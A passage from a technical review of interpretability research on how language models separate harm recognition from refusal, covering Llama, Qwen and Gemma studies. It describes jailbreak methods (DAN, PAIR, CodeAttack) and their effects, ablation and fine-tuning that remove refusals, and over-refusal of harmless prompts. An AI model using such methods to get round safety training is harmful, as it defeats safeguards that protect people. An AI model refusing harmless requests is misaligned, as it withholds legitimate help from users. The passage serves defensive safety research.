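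According to the project page, fine-tuning had little effect on the refusal reading either, even though it reversed the model's behaviour. If the model had stopped refusing because its refusal signal faded, that reading should have dropped. If both readings stayed the same, fine-tuning may have moved the threshold for refusal or changed a later step. Either change could also happen in a model with a single axis for harm and refusal.

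### Different harms, similar refusals

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. This would make sense if a model recognised fraud and violence in different ways but used the same mechanism to refuse both kinds of request.

They suggest that this may help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to behave badly in one area also behaves badly in others. If the fine-tuning mostly changes a representation of refusal that all areas share, its effects would spread to other areas.

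But the positions of the tokens could produce the same difference. The last token of an instruction varies between prompts (it may be "bomb" in one and "account" in another), so its activation probably holds a good deal about the topic, whereas the last token of the template is always the same. Directions for fraud and violence would then differ at the instruction's last token partly because the topics differ, whether or not the model represents the two harms differently. Comparing each category with harmless requests on the same topic, such as bank fraud with ordinary banking, would remove much of the difference due to topic.

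### Three jailbreaks with different readings

Chua and colleagues used the two-token method to study why jailbreaks work. They computed both prompt directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token they read from. The model presumably refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, so the choice of prompts doesn't separate harm from refusal. The labels "harm" and "refusal" therefore depend on Zhao and colleagues being right about what each token encodes.

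They then measured successful jailbreaks along both directions. These are the results at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | Method | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Asks the model to play a character | High | Low |
| PAIR | Has another model reword the request until it works | Below that of harmless prompts | High |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as a coding task | Close to that of harmless prompts | Close to that of harmless prompts |

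DAN prompts score higher than PAIR prompts for harm but lower for refusal. If both scores rose with a single hidden quantity, the two attacks would rank in the same order on both. State-trace analysis tests for this kind of reversal, which is better evidence against a single axis than low cosine similarity.

The PAIR result is puzzling because the refusal reading was high even though the attacks succeeded and the model answered. The reading evidently did not determine whether the model refused. The result also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

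PAIR's low harm reading may come partly from its wording. The effect was strongest in the first few and last few layers. In the first few, the model has done little processing, so the activation still mostly reflects the token itself. Chua and colleagues suggest that the reworded requests resemble educational questions, which would fit either an effect of wording or the model recognizing less harm. The reversal was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts both had moderate to high readings in both directions.

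The harm reading recovered during the reply. It was about as high with DAN and PAIR as for ordinary harmful content, and moderate with CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. They measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes high readings more likely, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

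The refusal reading also rose in the DAN and PAIR replies, while the model was complying. Chua and colleagues think the signal comes too late to change a reply the model has already begun. Alternatively, the refusal direction may partly measure harm, which would fit its overlap with the harm direction in the reply.

### Training a model to link harm and refusal

If some jailbreaks work because the model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, strengthening the link between the two should stop them. HARC, a training method from Chua and colleagues, is meant to strengthen that link. It uses LoRA, a common technique that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them.

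Let p be the cosine between the activation at the last token of the instruction and the harm direction, and let q be the cosine between the activation at the last token of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is:

L = max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

Here m is the level that both readings should reach. If m were 0.3, a DAN prompt with a harm reading of 0.4 and a refusal reading of −0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, all from the low refusal reading. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p) + max(0, q), which pushes both readings down to 0 or below. HARC applies the same penalties to the readings in the reply.

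Training with HARC raises the harm and refusal readings together on harmful prompts and lowers them together on harmless ones. This links the two readings, although no term in the formula makes refusal depend on harm. Training also sharply increased the cosine between the two prompt directions in the layers HARC targeted, and the cosine stayed higher in later layers, so the model moved closer to a single axis.

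The table compares HARC with ordinary training on the same harmful prompts and refusals. The second column averages four kinds of jailbreak, and the last gives refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed | CodeAttack alone | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
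| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC blocked more jailbreaks than ordinary training and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals, while average scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same as for the original models. Linking the directions probably contributed, but HARC also penalizes changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, and ordinary training did not. That penalty could account for part of the drop in unnecessary refusals.

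Chua and colleagues found that training on the prompt alone or the reply alone protected about as well on average as training on both. Using both positions mainly reduced over-refusal. They had expected to need both because some attacks disguise the harm in the prompt, so it becomes visible only in the reply.

CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to stop. Chua and colleagues explain that its activations are almost perpendicular to both directions, so the penalty has almost no effect on them. The formula implies otherwise. The strength with which a cosine penalty pushes on an activation h is proportional to:

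sin θ / ‖h‖

where θ is the angle between the activation and the direction. This is largest at 90°, so the penalty should push hardest on perpendicular activations of a given length. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training prompts didn't include enough requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues propose a related remedy, which is to include such attacks when computing the directions.

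Someone with access to the model's weights can also easily undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how little of the model HARC changes, which they say is also why it preserves general ability.

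## Where in the network harm is recognised and refusal is produced

Zhao and colleagues separated harm recognition from refusal by reading a model at two tokens. Weng and colleagues mostly read it at one token and ask whether each is carried by early or late layers, and by attention modules or MLPs. Their main comparison covers 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model its developers made from it through further training, called post-training.

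### A score for recognition and a score for refusal

To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues train a linear probe to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from the vector that one module adds to the residual stream (aₗ for attention or mₗ for the MLP), and score the probe by its AUC. They use 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched sentence structures, 70 for training and 30 for testing. They also compare probes on the residual stream just before and just after a module adds its vector, which shows whether the addition makes harm easier to detect.

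To measure refusal, they convert the activation at any layer into next-word probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. Their refusal evidence score is then:

S = log(probability of refusal words) − log(probability of compliance words)

The refusal words include "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance words include "Sure", "Here" and "First". A module's refusal writing is the change in S when the module adds its vector. Weng and colleagues average this change over harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless prompts, so a module that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal scores zero.

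S subtracts the log probability of compliance words from that of refusal words, so it treats the two as opposites by construction. Suppose one MLP raises the probability of refusal words from 10% to 40% and lowers that of compliance words from 20% to 10%. Another leaves refusal words at 10% and lowers compliance words from 20% to 2.5%. Both MLPs raise the ratio of refusal to compliance words from 0.5 to 4, so both get a writing score of log 8, or about 2.1, even though the second only makes a compliant opening less likely. Reporting the two logarithms separately would show the difference.

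Weng and colleagues checked whether their results depend on the choice of words. Across three chat models and four word lists, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in 11 of 12 combinations. Two of the lists came from words common in the models' own refusals and answers, but these lists also contrast refusal words with compliance words.

### Harm information arrives through attention

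In all 36 models, probes detected harm better from attention updates than from MLP updates, on average across layers. The gap was largest in the early layers. Adding the attention update to the residual stream also made harm easier to detect there, mostly in early layers, while adding the MLP update made almost no difference.

The design of these networks makes this result likely for almost any property of a prompt. In the chat models, Weng and colleagues read the last token before the answer, which belongs to the template and is the same for every prompt. Information about the request can reach that token only through attention, because an MLP processes each token separately. An MLP can make harm easier for a linear probe to find, but it can't add information about the request. Repeating the comparison with a neutral property, such as whether the prompt is about cooking or sport, would show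 whether the result is specific to harm.

Falcon-Mamba 7B has no attention and instead passes information between tokens through a running state that it updates at each token. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that probes can read harm from the modules that do this. The test prompts had matched wording, and a probe that saw only surface features scored an AUC of 0.54, where chance is 0.5. The result is some evidence that harm recognition appears in whichever part of a network moves information between tokens, whether or not that part is attention.

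### Refusal words come mostly from MLPs

In all 18 chat models, MLPs contributed more than attention did to harm-selective refusal, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network. The larger role of MLPs is less predictable from the design, because attention modules also add vectors to the residual stream and could favour refusal words directly.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared each component's output with a refusal direction and found, by contrast, that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts came mainly from attention. MLP outputs pointed towards refusal about equally on both kinds of prompt, while several attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) did so only on harmful ones.

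The two studies may disagree because they use different measures. If the refusal direction came from the usual comparison of harmful with harmless prompts, it also contains information about harm. Attention heads that carry harm information would then align with it whether or not they make refusal words more likely. Weng and colleagues' score, S, avoids this problem because it measures only the effect on words, but it may capture how a refusal is phrased as well as whether the model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating a set of refusal features at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B changed some replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings about the request. Such a change would lower S even if the model still withheld what the user asked for.

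### What post-training changes

Post-training increased refusal writing by MLPs in all 18 pairs and by attention in 12. It did not systematically improve how well probes could read harm from either module. To check whether the MLP increase was specific to refusal, Weng and colleagues compared refusal writing with writing towards 16 control lists of unrelated words. For MLPs, the ratio of refusal writing to control writing rose from 1.1 before post-training to 4.2 after it.

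A base model carries readable harm information but shows little sign of turning it into refusal. This is good evidence that harm recognition and refusal have different causes, but weaker evidence that post-training leaves harm recognition unchanged. AUC measures how much two groups overlap, so once they no longer overlap, it stays at 1 however far apart they move. Post-training could therefore strengthen the harm signal without changing the AUC.

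The result also leaves open how a chat model represents harm and refusal after post-training. Post-training might connect refusal words to an existing harm axis, so that a single quantity could drive both harm recognition and refusal. If so, a direction taken from the base model should control refusals in the chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested this with directions built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The direction changed during post-training, and the base model's version had only a limited effect in the chat model. Either refusal in the chat model depends on more than the base model's contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, or post-training also moved the harm direction.

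Weng and colleagues' most striking figure concerns depth. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the positive refusal writing by MLPs in base models, and 64% in chat models. But this comparison gave the chat models their usual template and read them at the start of the answer, while it read the base models at the end of the plain input. Weng and colleagues repeated it for six pairs with identical text and the same token position:

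| Model | Net refusal writing, before → after | Share from the final quarter, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

The amount of refusal writing increased in every pair, but the share from the final quarter increased in only two. Much of the rise from 23% to 64% therefore seems to depend on the chat template, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refuse less without it.

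### The training method matters too

Developers' own chat models differ in data as well as training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models themselves (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B), using three methods on each. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. A variant adds written reasoning about whether the request is harmful before each reply. The third method, ORPO, trains the model to prefer one reply in a pair over the other. The data for all three methods came from the same two collections, but ORPO needed a different selection of prompts.

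In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO gave refusal directions that were more like each other than like the direction from reasoning-based training. The method also changed which modules mattered. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one prompt into the run on another and records how the output changes:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
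|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head dominates, and it suppresses refusal | One late MLP dominates | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects from attention and MLPs | Mostly MLPs | Similar effects from attention and MLPs |
| Qwen3 8B | Mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs |

In Qwen, MLPs have the largest effects under every method, but after reasoning-based training one late MLP strongly suppresses refusal instead of producing it. In Gemma and Llama, the relative effects of attention and MLPs depend on the method. The tendency of MLPs to produce refusal therefore looks more like a common result of training than a fixed feature of these networks. Gemma's ranking of components was also unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, except after reasoning-based training.

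They also steered Gemma and Qwen towards refusal at what they called recognition layers, where the refusal direction is longest relative to the activations, and execution layers, where patching has the largest effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the recognition layers cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 at the execution layers. This is consistent with recognition leading to refusal, but the recognition layers come earlier, so more layers remain to amplify the steering. The length of a direction built from harmful and harmless prompts also can't show that a layer represents harm rather than refusal.

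### Testing the link between the two stages

Harm information in early attention and refusal words from late MLPs could be two unrelated facts. To test whether one leads to the other, Weng and colleagues used patching on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts:

1. They ran the model on a harmless prompt and recorded its refusal score, S₀.
2. They ran it again, replacing the attention updates in a few middle layers with those from the matching harmful prompt. This gave S₁.
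3. They repeated the replacement but forced the MLPs in a few later layers to add the same vectors as in the first run. This gave S₂.

The total effect of the replacement splits into two parts:

S₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₀)

The first part, S₁ − S₂, is what restoring the later MLPs removes, and the rest reaches the output by other routes. If attention affects refusal only through those MLPs, the first part should be the whole effect. The restored MLPs removed 64% of it in Llama 3.1 8B, 65% in Qwen3 8B and 82% in Gemma 4 12B, but only 19% in Qwen 3.5 9B. (These figures are for the models without reasoning.) The models' replies to 100 harmless prompts changed in a similar way:

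| Model | Refusals normally | Attention replaced | Attention replaced, later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three models, Weng and colleagues restored later attention updates instead of MLPs at the same layers. This removed at most 19% of the effect, and in two of them it made the effect larger. The MLPs therefore matter, but it is less clear which ones, because restoring a random choice of later MLPs removed 30% of the effect in Qwen3 and 74% in Gemma 4.

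These results support a route from attention through later MLPs to refusal words in three of the four models. They don't show that this route carries a judgment of harm, because the replaced attention updates contain everything that differs between the two prompts, including their topics and any sign of refusal that formed at earlier template tokens. A model with a single axis could also pass the test if attention delivered one quantity and the MLPs turned it into words.

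Weng and colleagues replaced single MLP updates, which moved the refusal score in the expected direction, but they report no harm readings after the replacement. Probing for harm in later layers after such a replacement would distinguish a single axis from separate dimensions, because the harm reading should change only if the model has a single axis.

*SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers to save computation. It gives two examples in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified the prompt as harmful, but whether the model refused depended on whether a single layer ran. In one, skipping a later layer turned a refusal into compliance. In the other, running a layer that the model had skipped turned compliance into a refusal. These examples show that refusal requires further processing after harm becomes readable. They don't show whether the later layers also change the model's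 judgment of harm, because a probe at layer 16 can't detect changes made after that layer.

### What two scores add to one

Weng and colleagues also gave each prompt a harm score, averaged from the harm probes on selected attention layers, and a refusal score, averaged from how strongly selected MLPs write the refusal signal. Direct harmful requests scored high on both, and ordinary harmless ones scored low on both. Among the jailbreaks, ReNeLLM prompts, which disguise a request as another task such as completing code, had the lowest harm scores. PAIR and AutoDAN prompts had higher harm scores, but their refusal scores were still low.

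This is the opposite of Chua and colleagues' result for PAIR in Llama 3.1 8B, where the harm reading was low and the refusal reading was high. The two teams took readings from different tokens and layers and measured refusal differently. An attack's position on the two dimensions evidently depends on how researchers measure them, so neither result alone is strong evidence about why PAIR works.

Weng and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, from the harm and refusal scores, whether to add a reminder to the prompt about safety, helpfulness or both. The average error over three groups of prompts was 43.0% with the harm score alone, 41.4% with the refusal score alone and 39.3% with both. Using both scores helped in six of eight models. The gain is too small to rule out that the two scores measure the same quantity, because combining two imperfect measures of one quantity also reduces error,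 as their random errors partly cancel.

### When a reasoning model settles on refusal

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which adds hundreds or thousands of tokens at which a refusal could form. Weng and colleagues tracked both scores through the chain of thought in six Qwen3 and Qwen 3.5 models. Probes could read harm at every sampled position, although less well in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. MLPs wrote refusal only weakly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, but the median score rose to 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was 13.9.

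The jump shows where refusal words appear, but not when refusal becomes the fixed outcome. In the middle of a chain of thought, the next word is rarely "Sorry" or "Sure", whether or not the model eventually refuses. S can hardly be large there, so the timing of the jump partly results from how the score is defined. A more direct way to find out when the outcome becomes fixed is to hold part of the reasoning constant and measure how much the answers still vary.

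Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this with four models and 2,446 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain five answers. They scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, then compared the standard deviation over all of a prompt's answers with the standard deviation among answers that shared a chain:

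| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after the same chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no influence, because five answers tend to vary less than 25. If a model complied fully 4% of the time and otherwise refused, regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.15 for 25 answers and 0.075 for five. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The drop for GPT-OSS is far too large for this effect to explain.

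The evidence is clearer for single prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested one request about identity theft on the distilled Llama model, which was trained to imitate the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They sampled ten answers after each of five chains of thought. The model refused in all ten answers after three of the chains and complied in all ten after the other two. In such cases, something in the reasoning determines the outcome before the answer begins.

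The first sentence of a model's reasoning can strongly affect whether it complies. When the distilled Llama model's reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", its average compliance score was 0.98. When it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. The distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same larger model, scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences. In GPT-OSS, which had explicit safety training, the outcome settled more gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the reasoning made a large difference, so these patterns may not be typical.

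Both opening sentences mention the same crime, so comparing them could help separate harm recognition from refusal. If probes detected the same level of harm after each, the model's behaviour would have changed without a change in its recognition of harm. If they detected less harm after "I'm trying to figure out", the first-person wording might have made the request look less harmful. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not measure harm separately.

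In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes to predict even earlier, from the first token of the reasoning, whether the final answer would be a refusal. In four models, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. They scored harmful and harmless prompts separately as well as together, so the probes did more than tell the two groups apart. The probes could still have relied on how harmful each request was, since models presumably refuse the most harmful requests most often.

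Ri and colleagues found that, after the first 20% of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. The usual outcome was the same with reasoning on or off for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

A probe can predict refusals well across prompts because most prompts nearly always lead to the same outcome. This is compatible with the finding that the chain of thought affects refusal, because Yamaguchi and colleagues measured variation within a prompt, and their clearest results came from the minority of prompts whose outcome varies. Together, the results suggest that many outcomes are largely predictable before any reasoning, that the early reasoning settles most of the rest, and that the refusal becomes visible in words at the start of the answer.

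In some models the outcome appears to change at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked the score of a refusal probe through the reasoning of models that often comply with harmful requests. The score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3 with reasoning on, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues describe the high scores both as recognition of harm and as an intention to refuse.

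Yin and colleagues' probe can't separate harm recognition from refusal, because they trained it on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to harmless ones. It might respond mostly to harm during the reasoning and mostly to the lack of a refusal at the end, in which case the models would have recognised the harm throughout without ever being set to refuse. Yin and colleagues traced the drop in the probe's score at the end of the reasoning to a small number of attention heads, and ablating about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Attention in these models therefore affects refusal as well as carrying information about harm.

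Ablating a single direction also gave less clear results than in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues built refusal directions from the template tokens before the reasoning or from the reasoning itself. Ablating them increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. Scores on ordinary reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30%, so some of the extra compliance may come from a general disturbance of the model's reasoning.

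### Harm and refusal directions that start out opposed

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, computed a harm direction and a refusal direction at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The cosine between the two directions was close to −0.9 in early layers and approached the range for random pairs of vectors in late layers. They conclude that harm and refusal start out tightly linked and become independent with depth.

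A cosine of −0.9 is surprising under any of the structures considered so far, because it means that moving towards harm also moves away from refusal. If the two formed one axis, or if training made them rise together, the cosine should not be strongly negative.

The way Wu and colleagues built the directions offers a simpler explanation. They ran each model normally and again with the attention heads most important for refusal ablated. Let H and B be the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the normal model, and H₀ and B₀ the averages with those heads ablated. Their directions are then approximately:

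harm = H₀ − B₀

refusal = (H − H₀) − (B − B₀)

The aim of the second formula is to keep only what the ablated heads contribute on harmful prompts, and to cancel any side effects of the ablation. Rearranging it gives:

refusal = (H − B) − (H₀ − B₀) = (H − B) − harm

The refusal direction contains the harm direction with a minus sign. This is this report's observation, and Wu and colleagues do not discuss it. If ablating the heads leaves the harm contrast unchanged, the two harm terms cancel. If the ablation makes the contrast larger, some of the harm term remains in the refusal direction with a negative sign.

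A model with two numbers per activation shows how strong the effect can be. Let the first number stand for harm and the second for refusal, so that the two are perpendicular. Suppose that the harm contrast is 1 with the heads ablated and 0.8 without, and that an early layer contains only a little refusal, 0.1. Then:

harm = (1, 0)

refusal = (0.8, 0.1) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.1)

cosine = −0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ −0.89

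If refusal grows to 3 in a late layer and nothing else changes, the refusal direction becomes (−0.2, 3) and the cosine is −0.07. This reproduces the whole pattern Wu and colleagues found, even though harm and refusal are separate at every layer of the example.

Random error in H₀ − B₀, which the two directions share, also lowers the cosine. Wu and colleagues trained probes instead of subtracting averages, so the algebra only approximates their directions. Whether this algebra explains the cosine of −0.9 depends on how the ablation changed the harm contrast. Comparing H − B with H₀ − B₀ at each layer could show how much it changed.

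### Ambiguous prompts

Their behavioural test doesn't depend on the cosine. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that can have a harmless or a harmful meaning, half of them requests for stories and half requests for instructions. They then steered each model along its harm direction and counted how often it took the harmful meaning, and how often it then refused:

| Model | Harmful readings out of 100 | Share of those that ended in refusal |
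|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 93.8% |

When steered, Llama usually wrote something dark and added a warning. This is a harmful reading without a refusal, which would be possible if harm recognition and compliance were separate dimensions. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmful reading nearly always came with a refusal, so the two separate clearly only in Llama.

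The results for Mistral and Qwen fit a sequence in which recognition leads to refusal, but they also fit a single axis. They could also arise if the harm direction in these models mainly produced refusals, because Wu and colleagues used the model's reply to judge how it had interpreted the question. A refusal of an innocent question therefore counts as evidence that the model took it to be harmful.

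Llama's result has other possible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama rarely refused grim stories because chat models don't normally have to refuse them. Their examples of refusal in Llama come from the requests for instructions. A single axis with two cut-offs could also produce harmful readings without refusals, if steering moved prompts far enough for the model to take the darker meaning but not far enough for it to refuse.

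Ruling that out requires the opposite case, in which a model refuses a request it does not judge harmful. Wu and colleagues nearly tested for this when they added the refusal direction to 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Refusals rose from 0 to 96 in Llama, 42 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. But they recorded only whether the models refused, not whether the models now judged the requests harmful.

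## Harmless requests that are refused

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests even without steering, a mistake called over-refusal. Harm readings on these prompts directly test the one-axis view, because a model with a single axis can refuse a harmless request only if it represents the request as harmful.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, 25 for each of ten types. One asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Others mention violence in video games, ask for the definition of a crime or request a fictional character's password. Another 200 prompts are harmful versions with as few changes as possible, for example asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process.

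With its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words. This explanation is compatible with both a single axis and separate dimensions, because an alarming word could raise the model's estimate of how harmful the request is or trigger a refusal directly.

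When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 called the question harmful and illegal, apparently taking "coke" to mean the drug. But when asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, it declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had registered the harmless setting and refused anyway. As with the dangers of yoga, the stated reasons may be excuses, so the replies can't establish whether the model refuses harmless requests because it mistakes them for harmful ones.

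### Separating harm from alarming words

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon crossed actual harm with alarming wording, using 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. Kwon fixed the list of alarming words before looking at any results. The harm score is the probability given by a linear probe at the last token of the prompt. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

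| Prompts | Source | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.04 |

Removing alarming words from harmful prompts changed neither the refusal rate nor the harm score. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that wording has a smaller effect, which shows up as over-refusal.

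The two groups of harmful prompts come from the same collection, so a difference in source doesn't confound the comparison between them. But the model refused every prompt in both groups, so alarming words could not increase refusals. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. Kwon describes the difference of 7 percentage points between the harmful groups as a small but real effect of wording. If this run also used 120 prompts per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to 19 percentage points, so chance could explain it.

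The harmless comparison has a different problem, which Kwon acknowledges, because all the harmless prompts with alarming words come from XSTest and all those without come from Alpaca. XSTest prompts are all single-sentence questions, so the gap between 59% and 8% may partly reflect style. Kwon treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of wording. Rewriting each XSTest prompt in neutral words, such as replacing "kill" with "stop" in a question about a Python process, would isolate that effect.

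Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much harm and wording each change the log odds of refusal. Qwen's coefficients were 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for wording. The harm coefficient is a poor measure of the effect's size because Qwen refused every harmful prompt. The best-fitting coefficient would therefore be infinite, and the finite value must come from a limit built into the fitting method. SmolLM2's coefficients, 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording, are more informative.

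### Whether one cut-off could explain the refusals

The average harm score of 0.23 covers both the harmless prompts that Qwen refused and the ones it answered. Qwen refused 59% of them, and no score can be below 0, so the refused prompts average at most 0.23 / 0.59, or about 0.39. The probe therefore scores them well below the harmful prompts.

A single axis could still produce this result if the cut-off for refusal were low, say at a harm score of 0.2. Every harmful prompt that the model answers would then have to score below 0.2. Qwen answered no harmful prompts, so its results can't test this prediction.

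SmolLM2's average harm score on harmful prompts was 0.96, although it normally refused only 63% of them. Since no score can exceed 1, the 37% it answered must average at least 0.89. If a single cut-off on the harm score decided which prompts SmolLM2 refused, the harmless prompts it refused would also have to average at least 0.89. That seems unlikely, because refused harmless prompts average at most 0.39 in Qwen.

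This is evidence against a single axis, but the probe's training data weakens it. Kwon trained the probe on harmful prompts from AdvBench, and it gives AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 but harmful XSTest prompts only 0.49. The answered harmful prompts may therefore score higher than the refused harmless ones partly because their wording is closer to AdvBench's. A fair test would take both groups from XSTest.

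### The cosine that Kwon withdrew

Kwon's retracted claim of a separate refusal feature was based on a cosine of about 0.1 between harm and refusal directions, measured only on XSTest. In that dataset, harm and refusal differ mostly because models refuse harmless prompts with alarming wording. These prompts end up in the refused group, so subtracting the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones gives a direction that partly tracks wording. The angle between that direction and the harm direction therefore partly measures the difference between alarming wording and actual harm.

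A model with two numbers per activation shows how this confound can make harm and refusal look independent. Let the first number be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and let the second be w for prompts with alarming words and 0 for the rest. The model has no separate refusal feature and refuses if either number is above 0. With equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt:

harm direction = (1, 0)

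average of refused prompts = (2/3, 2w/3)

average of answered prompts = (0, 0)

cosine = 1 / √(1 + w²)

The cosine is 0.71 if alarming words move the activation as far as harm does (w = 1), 0.32 if they move it three times as far, and 0.10 if they move it ten times as far. The same model gives a cosine of 1 on prompts without alarming words, so the low values come from the choice of prompts, much as arousal made the two PANAS scales look independent.

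Kwon's retraction removes one argument for a separate refusal feature but doesn't establish that there is a single axis. The model in this example refuses harmless prompts while its harm number stays at 0, which a one-axis model can't do. The two-by-two experiment measured refusal rates and harm scores, not directions, so it doesn't give a corrected cosine.

The same caution applies to other low cosines. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal readings in GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model. The harm reading separates harmful from harmless prompts by about five standard deviations, but this does not rule out the confound, because the alarming wording enters the comparison through the refusal direction.

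### What over-refused prompts look like inside

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless. They base this on their readings at the last token of the instruction.

Weng and colleagues instead found signs of misjudgment. They split XSTest's harmless prompts by whether each model had refused them, then compared the two groups' harm scores (from attention) and refusal scores (from MLPs). In all three models they show, the refused group scored higher on both. Refused prompts also had higher harm scores in a second test set, *EvoRefuse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses an evolutionary search to find harmless instructions that models are likely to refuse.

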